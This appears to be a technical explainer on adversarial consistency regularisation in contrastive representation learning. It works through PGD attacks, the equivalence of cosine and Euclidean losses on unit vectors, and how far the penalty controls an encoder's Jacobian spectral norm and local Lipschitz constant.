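# Adversarial consistency regularisation in contrastive representation learning: does it work as a Lipschitz-style defence?

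## What does the penalty compare, and why might it protect a model?

Adversarial consistency regularisation trains a neural network so that small, deliberately harmful changes to an input have little effect on its output. At each training step, an algorithm searches for the small change that moves the output furthest. The training loss then includes a penalty on the distance between the outputs for the original and changed inputs. Researchers use the method in contrastive representation learning, where a network learns from unlabelled data to turn images or other inputs into vectors for later tasks. They often describe the penalty as a limit on the network's local Lipschitz constant, the most that the network stretches distances between nearby inputs, and therefore as a defence against attack.

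### Encoders and contrastive learning

An encoder is a network f that maps an input x to a vector z = f(x), called the representation. Later tasks use the representation in place of the raw input. For example, a user can freeze the encoder and train a small classifier on its outputs, which takes far fewer labels than training a whole network.

Contrastive learning trains the encoder without labels. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which makes two random variants, or "views", of each image by cropping and resizing it, distorting its colours and blurring it. The two views of an image are a positive pair, and the views of all other images in the batch are negatives. Training brings the vectors of a positive pair together and moves them away from the negatives. Chen and colleagues place a projection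 head, a small network with one hidden layer, between the encoder and the loss. They discard the head after training, so later tasks use the encoder's output rather than the projected vector on which the loss acts.

The usual loss is InfoNCE, a name that comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. Their formula has no temperature. The version now in common use does, and He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, write it as:

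L = −log [ exp(q·k₊/τ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/τ) ]

Here q is the vector of one view, k₊ is the vector of the other view of the same image, and the sum runs over k₊ and K negatives. All vectors have length one, so q·k is the cosine of the angle between q and k. The formula is the loss of a classifier that must pick k₊ out of K + 1 candidates.

The temperature τ sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. Suppose the positive has similarity 0.9 and a negative has 0.8. At τ = 0.07, the value He and colleagues use, the positive gets about 4.2 times the weight of the negative. At τ = 0.5, it gets only 1.2 times as much.

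Vectors of length one lie on the unit hypersphere. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, point out that without this constraint a network could make the classifier's choice arbitrarily sharp just by scaling up all its vectors. They also prove that, as the number of negatives grows without limit, the loss splits into two terms. The first is smallest when the two vectors of every positive pair coincide, and the second is smallest when the vectors spread evenly over the hypersphere, if an encoder can achieve that.

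Ordinary contrastive learning therefore already includes a form of consistency, but only across random crops, colour changes and blurs. It does not prepare an encoder for changes that an attacker picks. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, attacked models trained with SimCLR and found them vulnerable.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change r to the input, chosen to do the most damage within a stated limit on its size. This limit is part of the threat model, which describes what the attacker can do and what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients.

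Two ways of measuring size are common:

- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of r. An attacker under an ℓ2 limit can make a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to many.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. An attacker under an ℓ∞ limit can change every pixel at once, each by at most ε.

The perturbation radius ε means little without its norm. A CIFAR-10 image (a small colour photograph from a standard set with ten classes) consists of 3,072 numbers. If an attacker changes each number by 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255, or about 0.03, and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74.

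The standard way to find a damaging perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the basis of both attack and defence. Under an ℓ∞ limit it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within ε of the input x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how each pixel value affects the loss.
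3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back: wherever a value now differs from the original by more than ε, set the difference to ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Under an ℓ2 limit, step 3 moves along the gradient itself, and step 4 shortens r to length ε if it has grown longer.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and radius. The attack must be stated because the result depends on it. Mądry and colleagues, whose figures are now of historical interest only, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against seven-step PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. It classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. At the same radius, its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. A measured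 robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, because a better attack may lower it.

### The training objective

An encoder has no class labels to get wrong, so the attacker needs a different target. In the method at issue here the target is the displacement, the Euclidean distance between the representations of the clean and the perturbed input. For one input x, the full training loss is:

L(x) = C(x) + λ × max ‖f(x + r) − f(x)‖₂, where the maximum runs over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε

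C(x) is the contrastive loss and the second term is the consistency loss. The weight λ sets how much stability counts relative to the contrastive task. Some versions replace the plain distance with the squared distance or one minus the cosine. On the unit hypersphere, these two alternatives are the same up to a constant factor.

In each training step, the inner maximisation plays the attacker's role, using PGD to vary r and make the displacement as large as it can while the weights stay fixed. The optimiser then updates the weights to lower the whole loss, with r held fixed. The random start matters more here than in an attack on a classifier. At r = 0 the displacement is zero, its lowest possible value, so the squared distance has zero gradient and a search that began at the clean input would never leave it.

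The worst perturbation changes when the weights do, so treating r as fixed during the weight update needs justification. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem: for smooth functions, the gradient at the exact worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply, because common networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Even so, the worst-case loss fell steadily in their experiments with classifiers. If PGD misses the worst perturbation, the penalty understates the largest displacement, and the weight update uses the wrong perturbation.

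The consistency loss is not enough by itself, because an encoder that gives every input the same representation has zero displacement everywhere but is useless. The contrastive term discourages this failure, known as collapse. If all vectors coincide, InfoNCE equals log(K + 1), the same loss as assigning equal probability to each of the K + 1 candidates.

A recent example with both terms is DyCo-CL, a method for recognising how a radio signal carries its data. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition*, add λ times a cosine consistency loss to a contrastive loss. Their version departs from the formula above in several ways:

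- The search does not maximise displacement. It looks for the perturbation that most changes the input's pattern of similarities to other inputs, as measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of difference between two probability distributions.
- The contrastive term compares the perturbed input with a mildly augmented view, so the perturbation enters both terms.
- The penalty compares outputs of the projection head.
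- A stop-gradient treats the clean vector as a constant, so the update moves only the perturbed vector towards it.

### Lipschitz constants, the Jacobian and the spectral norm

A Lipschitz constant limits how far a function can stretch distances. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, survey its uses in neural networks. An encoder has global Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

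‖f(u) − f(v)‖₂ ≤ L × ‖u − v‖₂

holds for every pair of inputs u and v. The local Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which the same inequality holds for every pair within a stated neighbourhood, such as all points within ε of x. It can be far smaller than the global constant, since the encoder may be steep only in places where no real data lie.

Zhao and colleagues use a narrower definition, which fixes one of the two points at x and takes the largest ratio of displacement to perturbation size. The two definitions can give very different numbers. For example, a function of one variable might stay at 0 until the input reaches 0.9, rise linearly to 0.1 at 0.91, and then stay there. With x = 0 and a radius of 1, the largest ratio under the narrower definition is 0.1/0.91, or about 0.11. The local Lipschitz constant over all pairs is 10, which is the slope between 0.9 and 0.91.

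For a small perturbation r, the encoder's output f(x + r) is approximately f(x) + Jr, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of each number in the representation with respect to each number in the input. The spectral norm of J is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. It equals the square root of the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ. Luo and colleagues give the Lipschitz constant of a single-output function on a convex domain as the greatest length of its gradient. For an encoder, which has many outputs, the spectral norm of the Jacobian replaces the gradient's length.

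A two-dimensional example shows how these quantities are related. Let the encoder map (x₁, x₂) to (3x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 3x₂). Its Jacobian has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) at every point, with singular values 4 and 2, so its local and global Lipschitz constants are both 4. The table gives the displacement for four perturbations.

| Perturbation r | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.071, −0.071) | 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.2 |
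| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| (0.071, 0.071) | 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.4 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.57 |

With an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, the largest displacement is the spectral norm times the radius, or 0.4. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the attacker can reach the corner (0.1, 0.1), which gives a displacement of 0.57. A real encoder is nonlinear, so its Jacobian changes from point to point.

The penalty might protect a model because, by the inequality, an attack of ℓ2 size ε moves the representation by at most L × ε, where L is the local Lipschitz constant around x. In the example, a classifier whose decision boundary lies 0.5 away from the clean representation gives the same answer under every attack of ℓ2 size 0.1. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) notes that if nothing constrains the encoder, an arbitrarily small change to the input can produce a large change in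 the representation, so robustness in representation space does not guarantee robustness to attacks on the input.

The same picture explains why the method searches for a perturbation instead of adding random noise. Suppose an encoder with 3,072 inputs stretches one direction by a factor of 4 and ignores all the others. Only a small part of a random perturbation's length lies along that direction, so the encoder typically multiplies its length by about 0.07. Training on noise would therefore barely reduce the weakness. Zhao and colleagues give a bound for this effect. In 256 dimensions, the chance that a random direction has a cosine above 0.3, in absolute value, with any given direction is below 1 in 50,000.

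### Where the idea came from

The method combines two earlier lines of work, one of which is virtual adversarial training. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) proposed this technique, which searches for the worst ℓ2 perturbation without using labels. It compares the model's predicted label probabilities before and after the perturbation, whereas the contrastive method compares representations. The longer journal version, *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), explains that the search targets the worst perturbation because smoothing a model with random noise often leaves it vulnerable in the one direction where it is most sensitive.

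In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) developed stability training for a more practical problem, getting image search to recognise near-duplicates after compression, resizing or cropping. For that task, they added a weighted Euclidean distance between the representations of an image and a noisy copy to the ordinary task loss. The consistency loss makes the same comparison, but stability training uses random Gaussian noise instead of an adversarial perturbation. They kept the noisy copies out of the task loss because training on them in the usual way hurt performance. On an image-ranking task, it cut the score from 7,312 to 6,300 at a noise level of 0.1, and to 5,065 at 0.2.

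Researchers began applying adversarial perturbations to contrastive learning in 2020. Kim and colleagues perturb an image to maximise its contrastive loss, so that the network confuses it with other images, and then add the perturbed copy to the positives. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tests three arrangements, the best of which adds a contrastive loss on two perturbed views to the usual loss on two clean views. *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses adversarial examples mainly to improve contrastive learning itself. None of these methods needs labels because, as *Robust Alignment* (2026) explains, robustness is stability around natural inputs, which a model can learn without being given the correct answers.

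The methods of Kim and Jiang use the perturbed copy in the contrastive loss, with no separate distance penalty. Zhao and colleagues use it in the contrastive loss and add a distance penalty. In both cases, training favours representations of the training inputs that change little under the perturbations the search finds. This does not guarantee that the local Lipschitz constant is small, or that an attack on a classifier built on the encoder will fail.

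## Are the cosine and Euclidean losses the same?

Some consistency losses penalise the squared Euclidean distance between the clean and perturbed representations, and others penalise one minus the cosine of the angle between them. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses the squared distance to make CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, more robust. *Sim-CLIP* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) uses the cosine for the same purpose. Zhao and colleagues train with the cosine but use the squared distance in their theoretical analysis. That substitution is valid only if both representations have length one.

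### The identity for unit vectors

Let u and v be the clean and perturbed representations, both of length one, and let θ be the angle between them. Multiplying out the squared distance gives:

‖u − v‖² = u·u − 2u·v + v·v = 1 − 2 cos θ + 1 = 2(1 − cos θ)

Half the squared distance therefore equals one minus the cosine. The distance itself is 2 sin(θ/2).

| Angle | 1 − cosine, or half the squared distance | Distance |
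|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.00015 | 0.017 |
| 10° | 0.015 | 0.174 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90° | 1 | 1.414 |
| 180° | 2 | 2 |

The squared distance is always twice the cosine loss, so the same encoders minimise both, and the worst perturbation for each input is the same under either loss. The gradients differ only by a factor of two, which doesn't affect the search when PGD runs under an ℓ∞ limit, because it uses only the signs of the gradient.

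The factor of two matters when the penalty is one term in a larger loss. A researcher who replaces the cosine loss with the squared distance must halve the weight λ to keep the same objective, so the weight of 0.6 that Zhao and colleagues use would become 0.3. Mean squared error averages over the coordinates. For vectors with 512 coordinates, it is 1/256 of the cosine loss, so λ must be 256 times as large.

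The gradients match only if the program normalises the vectors inside the loss. If v could move freely, the gradient of half the squared distance with respect to v would be v − u, and the gradient of 1 − u·v would be −u. They differ by v, which points straight out of the hypersphere. Backpropagating through the normalisation step removes this outward component, so both losses give the weights the same update.

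### Why the search needs a random start

The squared distance has zero gradient at the clean input, so the search cannot start there. The cosine loss is half the squared distance, so its gradient is zero there too.

The same problem arises in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced TRADES, a method that penalises differences between a classifier's outputs on clean and perturbed images. TRADES adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the input before the first step of the search.

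Near the clean input, half the squared displacement is approximately ½‖Jr‖², where J is the Jacobian of the representation and r is the perturbation. Its gradient, JᵀJr, is tiny when r is tiny, but such a small start is enough because PGD takes a step of fixed size whatever the gradient's length.

The gradient also lies closer than r does to the worst direction, the one that J stretches most. Power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies r by JᵀJ and rescales it, converges to this direction unless r starts exactly perpendicular to it. Miyato and colleagues use a version of this procedure for their ℓ2 search, and found that one iteration was enough for good results on their benchmarks.

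The two-dimensional encoder from the previous section, whose Jacobian has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), shows how fast this can be. Suppose the random start points along (1, 0), which the encoder stretches by a factor of 3.16. The gradient there points along (10, 6), which the encoder stretches by a factor of 3.91, close to the maximum of 4.

### What changes without the square

The training objective in the previous section penalises the distance, not its square. This does not affect the search for a single input's perturbation, because the perturbation with the largest distance also has the largest squared distance, but it does matter when training averages the loss over many inputs.

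Suppose encoder A has a displacement of 0.5 on each of two images, while encoder B has a displacement of 0.9 on one image and zero on the other. B does better on mean distance, with 0.45 against 0.5 for A, but A does better on mean cosine loss, with 0.125 against about 0.2 for B.

This comes from the gradients. The gradient of half the squared distance is the gradient of the plain distance multiplied by the distance itself. The cosine loss therefore scales the plain-distance gradient by 5.7 times as much for an input at 60 degrees as for one at 10 degrees. It puts most of its weight on the least stable inputs and very little on those that are already nearly stable.

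Wang and Isola's measure of how well positive pairs align allows for both versions, because it raises the distance to a power α that can be any positive number. There is little evidence on which power gives the more robust encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues tried a related change, replacing the squared Euclidean distance with the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 was 30.1% with the ℓ1 norm and 29.6% with the squared distance.

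### Vectors of different lengths

For vectors u and v of any length, the squared distance splits into two parts:

‖u − v‖² = (‖u‖ − ‖v‖)² + 2‖u‖‖v‖(1 − cos θ)

The squared Euclidean distance between u and v is the sum of (‖u‖ − ‖v‖)², which measures the change in length, and the cosine loss multiplied by 2‖u‖‖v‖. If a perturbation moves the representation from (3, 0) to (6, 0), the squared distance is 9, all from the change in length, and the cosine loss is zero. Moving it from (3, 0) to (0, 3) instead gives a squared distance of 18, all from the change in angle.

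A small raw displacement guarantees a small change of angle, provided the vectors are not too short. Dropping the length term from the formula bounds the distance between the normalised vectors by ‖u − v‖ / √(‖u‖‖v‖). For two vectors of length 10 that lie 1 apart, this bound is 0.1. Schlarmann and colleagues prove a similar bound, twice the raw distance divided by the longer length, which is 0.2 in this case. A small change of angle does not guarantee a small raw displacement, because a vector can change length without changing direction, as in the move from (3, 0) to (6, 0).

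When training starts from scratch, an encoder can lower a penalty on raw distance just by shrinking its vectors. InfoNCE depends only on the directions of the vectors, so shrinking them all by a factor of ten cuts the squared displacement by a factor of 100 but leaves every angle and the contrastive loss unchanged. Schlarmann and colleagues avoid this problem because they compare the perturbed representation with the fixed output of the original CLIP, so shrinking the vectors would increase the loss.

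Hossain and Imteaj argue that the cosine is the better choice for CLIP, partly because Euclidean distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to become nearly equal, which makes similar and dissimilar images hard to tell apart. This is not a reason to prefer the cosine for unit vectors, because if all the distances are nearly equal then so are all the cosines. Their other main reason is that the cosine depends only on direction, not length. This does distinguish the two losses for raw vectors, but it is an advantage only if later tasks do not use the length.

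### The Jacobian of a normalised encoder

Let g be an encoder whose output can have any length, and let f = g/‖g‖ be the normalised version. A small change in the input changes g by a small vector dg. The length of g then changes by f·dg, the part of dg that lies along f. The quotient rule gives the change in f:

df = (dg − f(f·dg)) / ‖g‖

Written with Jacobians, this is:

J_f = (1/‖g‖) (I − ffᵀ) J_g

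Here I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by I − ffᵀ removes the radial part of any change, the part that only lengthens or shortens the vector. Dividing by ‖g‖ converts the rest into a change of direction.

For example, suppose g = (3, 0) at some input and J_g has rows (6, 0) and (0, 1.5). The spectral norm of the raw Jacobian is 6. Removing the radial part leaves the row (0, 1.5), and dividing by 3 gives a spectral norm of 0.5. A perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.1 can therefore move the raw vector by about 0.6 but the normalised vector by only about 0.05.

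The penalty can also fall without the raw encoder becoming less steep, because of the division by ‖g‖. If the raw vector in the example grew from (3, 0) to (6, 0) and J_g stayed the same, the spectral norm of J_f would halve to 0.25.

Training with cosines tends to lengthen the raw vectors. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient of the cosine with respect to a raw vector g is perpendicular to g and has length sin θ/‖g‖. A perpendicular step always makes the vector longer. For example, a step of length 1 from (3, 0) leads to (3, 1) or (3, −1), both of length 3.16. Real training does not move each vector separately, because all inputs share the same weights, but the paper reports that the lengths also grow in practice across training methods. Longer vectors receive smaller gradients, which slows training.

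### When a later classifier is exposed

The cosine loss limits only how far a perturbation can turn the representation. Whether changes of length are dangerous depends on how the later classifier uses the vector:

- CLIP can classify an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of written class descriptions and choosing the highest cosine. Length has no effect on the choice.
- A linear classifier without constant terms is also safe from pure changes of length. Doubling the vector doubles every class score, so the same class has the highest score.
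- A linear classifier with constant terms is exposed. For example, a classifier might choose one class when the first coordinate is below 4.5 and another class when it is above. Moving the representation from (3, 0) to (6, 0) changes the answer, although the cosine loss is zero.
- A classifier that looks for the nearest stored example in Euclidean distance is exposed for the same reason, as is a further neural network that takes raw vectors as its input.

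Vision-language models pass CLIP's output vectors to a language model so that it can describe images or answer questions about them. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that these models use the vectors without normalising them. Fine-tuning CLIP with a cosine-based loss could change the vectors' lengths arbitrarily and make these models worse even on clean images. Normalising the vectors before passing them on would prevent this, but a model already trained on raw vectors would usually need retraining.

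### InfoNCE on a clean and perturbed pair

Some methods apply InfoNCE to the clean and perturbed pair instead of adding a separate distance penalty. With the perturbed vector as the query and the clean vector as the positive, the loss is:

L = −cos θ/τ + log S

S is the sum of exp(similarity/τ) over the positive and all the negatives. Apart from a constant, the term −cos θ/τ is the cosine loss divided by the temperature τ. The term log S also depends on the other inputs.

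The table shows the effect for a pair 10 degrees apart, with one negative. The plain cosine loss is 0.015 in every case.

| Similarity of the negative | InfoNCE at τ = 0.5 | InfoNCE at τ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.26 |

Training can therefore lower InfoNCE by moving the negative away, without changing the displacement. Using InfoNCE also changes the search for a perturbation. Draganov and colleagues show that its gradient includes a term from the other inputs, which usually remains when the clean and perturbed vectors coincide. A search that starts at the clean input can then move towards the negatives from its first step. It finds the perturbation that makes the input easiest to confuse with other inputs, which need not be the one with the largest displacement.

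*How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant in which S contains only negatives, each compared with the clean vector. The perturbed vector then enters the loss only through cos θ, so the worst perturbation is the same as for the plain cosine loss. The weight update still depends on the temperature and the negatives.

In this variant, cos θ = τ(log S − L), so the value of L does not determine the displacement unless S is also known. Liu and colleagues nevertheless use L to limit how much an attack can raise the loss of a later classifier. Their bound is a Lipschitz constant of the classifier's loss multiplied by

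√(2 − 2τ(ln(M + 1) − L))

where M is the number of negatives and L is now the average loss. This has the same form as √(2 − 2 cos θ), the distance between unit vectors, but with ln(M + 1) in place of log S. The replacement is accurate when there are many negatives and their similarities to the clean vector are close to zero. If most of the negatives point away from the clean vector, S is smaller than M + 1 and the formula understates the displacement.

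## Does the penalty control the encoder's local Lipschitz constant?

For a very small perturbation radius, the penalty measures the spectral norm of the Jacobian at each training input. At the radii used in practice, it limits how far a perturbation can move the representation from its clean position. This displacement can be small even when the Jacobian's norm or the local Lipschitz constant is large.

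### The small-radius result

Suppose the attacker has an ℓ2 limit of ε, and the loss is half the squared displacement, which equals one minus the cosine for unit vectors. The worst-case loss follows in four steps:

1. Linearise the encoder. For small r, f(x + r) − f(x) is approximately Jr, where J is the Jacobian at x.
2. Substitute this into the loss, which becomes ½‖Jr‖² = ½ rᵀJᵀJr.
3. Separate the length of r from its direction by writing the loss as ½‖r‖² × (rᵀJᵀJr / rᵀr). The fraction, known as a Rayleigh quotient, depends only on the direction of r.
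4. Maximise both factors. The largest length is ε. The largest value of the Rayleigh quotient is the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ, which is σ₁², the square of the spectral norm.

The result is:

max ½‖f(x + r) − f(x)‖² ≈ ½ε²σ₁²

Step 4 works because the Rayleigh quotient is a weighted average of J's squared singular values, where each weight is the share of r's squared length that lies along the corresponding singular direction. The average cannot exceed the largest squared singular value, and it equals that value when r lies entirely along the direction that J stretches most.

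For the two-dimensional encoder from the first section, where σ₁ is 4, the formula gives a loss of ½ × 0.01 × 16 = 0.08 at a radius of 0.1. This is half the square of the 0.4 displacement in the earlier table. If the loss is the distance instead of half its square, it equals εσ₁.

The faster the Jacobian changes, the smaller the radius must be. If moving the input by a distance d changes the Jacobian by at most Md in spectral norm, the largest displacement differs from εσ₁ by at most ½Mε².

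In this regime, the penalty adds λ × ½ε²σ₁² to the training loss, where σ₁ is the largest singular value, so doubling the radius ε has the same effect as quadrupling the weight λ. The penalty acts only on σ₁ until it falls below the second-largest singular value. The search then finds the other direction, and training starts to lower that direction's singular value.

Kreyssig and Woodland (2020), in *Cosine-Distance Virtual Adversarial Training for Semi-Supervised Speaker-Discriminative Acoustic Embeddings*, obtained an equivalent result for a network that turns speech into vectors for recognising speakers. They showed that their cosine loss in effect penalises the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. Their loss is half of (1 − cosine), so this eigenvalue equals σ₁²/2.

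### Finding the worst direction

An encoder with 3,072 inputs and 512 outputs has a Jacobian J with about 1.6 million entries for each image. Power iteration finds the input direction that changes the output most without computing all of them, because each step only multiplies a small perturbation by JᵀJ, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

Each multiplication enlarges the part of the perturbation along the worst direction more than the other parts. In the two-dimensional example, a second iteration raises the stretch factor from 3.91 to 3.99. Luo and colleagues give the error after T iterations as proportional to (σ₂/σ₁)^T, where σ₂ is the second-largest singular value.

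Researchers disagree about whether one iteration is enough. Kreyssig and Woodland found that further iterations hardly changed the direction. Miyato and colleagues also settled on one iteration, and Zhao and colleagues take one step. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, argue that a single iteration does not generally come close enough to the worst direction. They say this is why training against one-step attacks protects poorly against many-step attacks.

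Both positions can be right, depending on how much the largest singular value exceeds the others. Suppose an encoder has 256 inputs and 255 of its singular values are 1. The search starts from a typical random direction, whose squared length is divided equally among the singular directions.

| Largest singular value | Stretch after one iteration | Stretch after three iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
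| 2 | 1.08 | 1.96 |

If training lowers the largest singular value more than the others, the same number of iterations finds a worse perturbation later in training than at the start. The penalty then understates the spectral norm it is supposed to control.

### When adversarial training is a penalty on the Jacobian

Roth and colleagues prove an exact version of the small-radius result for networks built from linear layers and ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each pattern of active and inactive units corresponds to a region of the input space in which the network is linear, so its Jacobian is constant there.

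The theorem concerns the (p, q) operator norm of the Jacobian, which is the largest ℓq length of Jv over all v with an ℓp length of one. The spectral norm is the case p = q = 2. The theorem has four conditions:

- The network is piecewise linear.
- All perturbations within the radius ε stay inside the linear region that contains x.
- The step size of PGD tends to infinity.
- The attack maximises the ℓq distance between the logits of the clean and the perturbed input, under an ℓp limit. Logits are a classifier's raw class scores, before it converts them to probabilities. Both p and q must be 1, 2 or ∞.

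Under these conditions, adversarial training is equivalent to adding to the loss the (p, q) operator norm of the Jacobian at each training input, computed by power iteration.

The proof compares the two algorithms step by step. With an infinite step size, the new gradient completely outweighs the previous perturbation, and the projection puts the new perturbation on the boundary of the allowed set. Each perturbation therefore has the form εv, where v depends only on the latest gradient. Because the network is linear in this region, the logits change by exactly εJv, where J is the Jacobian. Backpropagation then multiplies by the transpose of the same Jacobian, Jᵀ. The attack thus alternates between multiplying by J and by Jᵀ and rescales after each round, which is power iteration. The training losses also match, since λ times the largest distance equals λε times the operator norm.

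This argument does not require the outputs to be class scores, so it also applies to a piecewise-linear encoder with the plain-distance penalty, provided the encoder does not normalise its output. But it shows only that the attack and power iteration are the same algorithm. If power iteration stops early or converges to the wrong direction, so does the attack, and neither gives the true operator norm.

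### The experiments on CIFAR-10

Roth and colleagues tested the relationship under conditions that the theorem does not cover. Their attacks maximised the usual classification loss instead of the distance between logits. PGD took ten steps, each one fifth of the radius. They chose an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, which was large enough for the attack to fool an ordinary network on almost every image. When they increased the step size during training, robustness rose and then levelled off, even at very large values, so the theorem's infinite step size seems to matter little in practice.

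They trained a convolutional network with seven hidden layers in four ways: with ordinary training, with adversarial training, with a penalty on the spectral norm of the Jacobian at each training input, and with a penalty on the spectral norm of each layer's weights. The weight penalty limits the product of these layer norms, which bounds the global Lipschitz constant. They set the strength of both penalties so that accuracy on clean images would roughly match that of adversarial training.

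| Training method | Clean accuracy | Singular values of the Jacobian | Robustness to PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | Large | Low |
| Adversarial | 83.6% | Much smaller | High |
| Jacobian penalty | 84.6% | Much smaller | Same as adversarial |
| Layer-weight penalty | 81.5% | Almost unchanged | Little gain |

Roth and colleagues measured the singular values on 200 randomly chosen test images and their perturbed copies, so the reduction extends beyond the training set. They took the measurements at the last hidden layer, the kind of layer that later tasks use as a representation, which makes the result more relevant to encoders than measurements at the logits would be.

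The Jacobian penalty can use either the singular value itself or the squared distance between the outputs at x and x + εv, where v is the worst direction for the Jacobian at x. Roth and colleagues found the squared distance slightly more stable, and their settings list a radius of 1.75 for it. They therefore appear to have compared adversarial training with another penalty on a finite displacement, which makes the comparison a less direct test of the Jacobian penalty. The result is still useful here because that penalty is close to the consistency loss, and it made a supervised classifier as robust to PGD as adversarial training did. The same was true for a larger network, a Wide ResNet.

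As the theory predicts, the attack perturbations also had high cosine similarity with the direction that the Jacobian stretches most, and progressively lower similarity with the directions it stretches less. This alignment weakened for every training method as the radius grew.

Roth and colleagues tested how far the linear approximation holds by moving away from test images in random and adversarial directions and comparing each network's output with the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network and the one with the Jacobian penalty stayed close to linear up to about the training radius, and their largest singular values stayed low over that distance. In the ordinary network, large singular values appeared close to the images.

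This last measurement is the paper's best evidence that such training lowers the local Lipschitz constant, because it includes the Jacobian at points around the input as well as at the input itself. But it is taken only along selected directions, so it would miss a steep region elsewhere in the neighbourhood.

An earlier experiment suggests that adversarial training shrinks the Jacobian less than penalising it directly does. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) measured the Jacobian's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, in handwritten-digit classifiers. On perturbed inputs, the average was 0.143 after adversarial training and 0.055 with a penalty on the Frobenius norm. Using both methods gave 0.0545, barely lower than the penalty alone.

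### What normalisation changes

Scaling the representation to unit length breaks the theorem's linearity condition, because f = g/‖g‖ is nonlinear even where the raw encoder g is linear. The small-radius formula still holds approximately, with the Jacobian of f in place of that of g, but it is no longer exact in any region.

The approximation is good when the perturbation moves the raw vector by much less than its own length. Otherwise it can miss the worst direction. In the earlier example, g = (3, 0) and its Jacobian has rows (6, 0) and (0, 1.5). Suppose g is linear. The Jacobian of f has a spectral norm of 0.5, so at a radius of 0.6 the formula gives a largest displacement of 0.3. The Jacobian of f maps the perturbation (−0.6, 0) to zero, but this perturbation moves the raw vector to (−0.6, 0), which points the opposite way. The actual displacement is therefore 2, the largest possible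 on the unit hypersphere.

*Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning* (Foster, Pukdee and Rainforth, 2020) adds a term to the contrastive loss that directly penalises the derivatives of the normalised representation with respect to the settings of image transformations, such as brightness. The penalty covers only the few directions in which these transformations change the image, and it averages over random changes to the settings instead of searching for the worst one. An encoder can therefore satisfy the penalty and still be very sensitive to a pattern of pixel changes that none of these transformations produces.

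### From a small radius to a finite one

Even when vector length is constant, the penalty at a finite radius can differ greatly from the Jacobian's norm. Two encoders illustrate this, each mapping a single input x to a point on the unit circle, described by its angle in radians.

In the first encoder, the angle is 0.01 × sin(1000x). Its slope at zero is 10, but the angle never moves more than 0.01 from zero. In the second, the angle is zero until x reaches 0.05, then rises linearly to 1 at x = 0.051 and stays there. The table compares them for a clean input at zero and a radius of 0.1.

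| Quantity | Ripple | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm at the clean input | 10 | 0 |
| Displacement that the small-radius formula predicts | 1 | 0 |
| Actual largest displacement | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Local Lipschitz constant within the radius | 10 | 1,000 |

The formula overstates the displacement a hundredfold for the ripple and predicts none for the step. A smooth version of the step would have a tiny slope at zero, so the formula would still severely underestimate the displacement.

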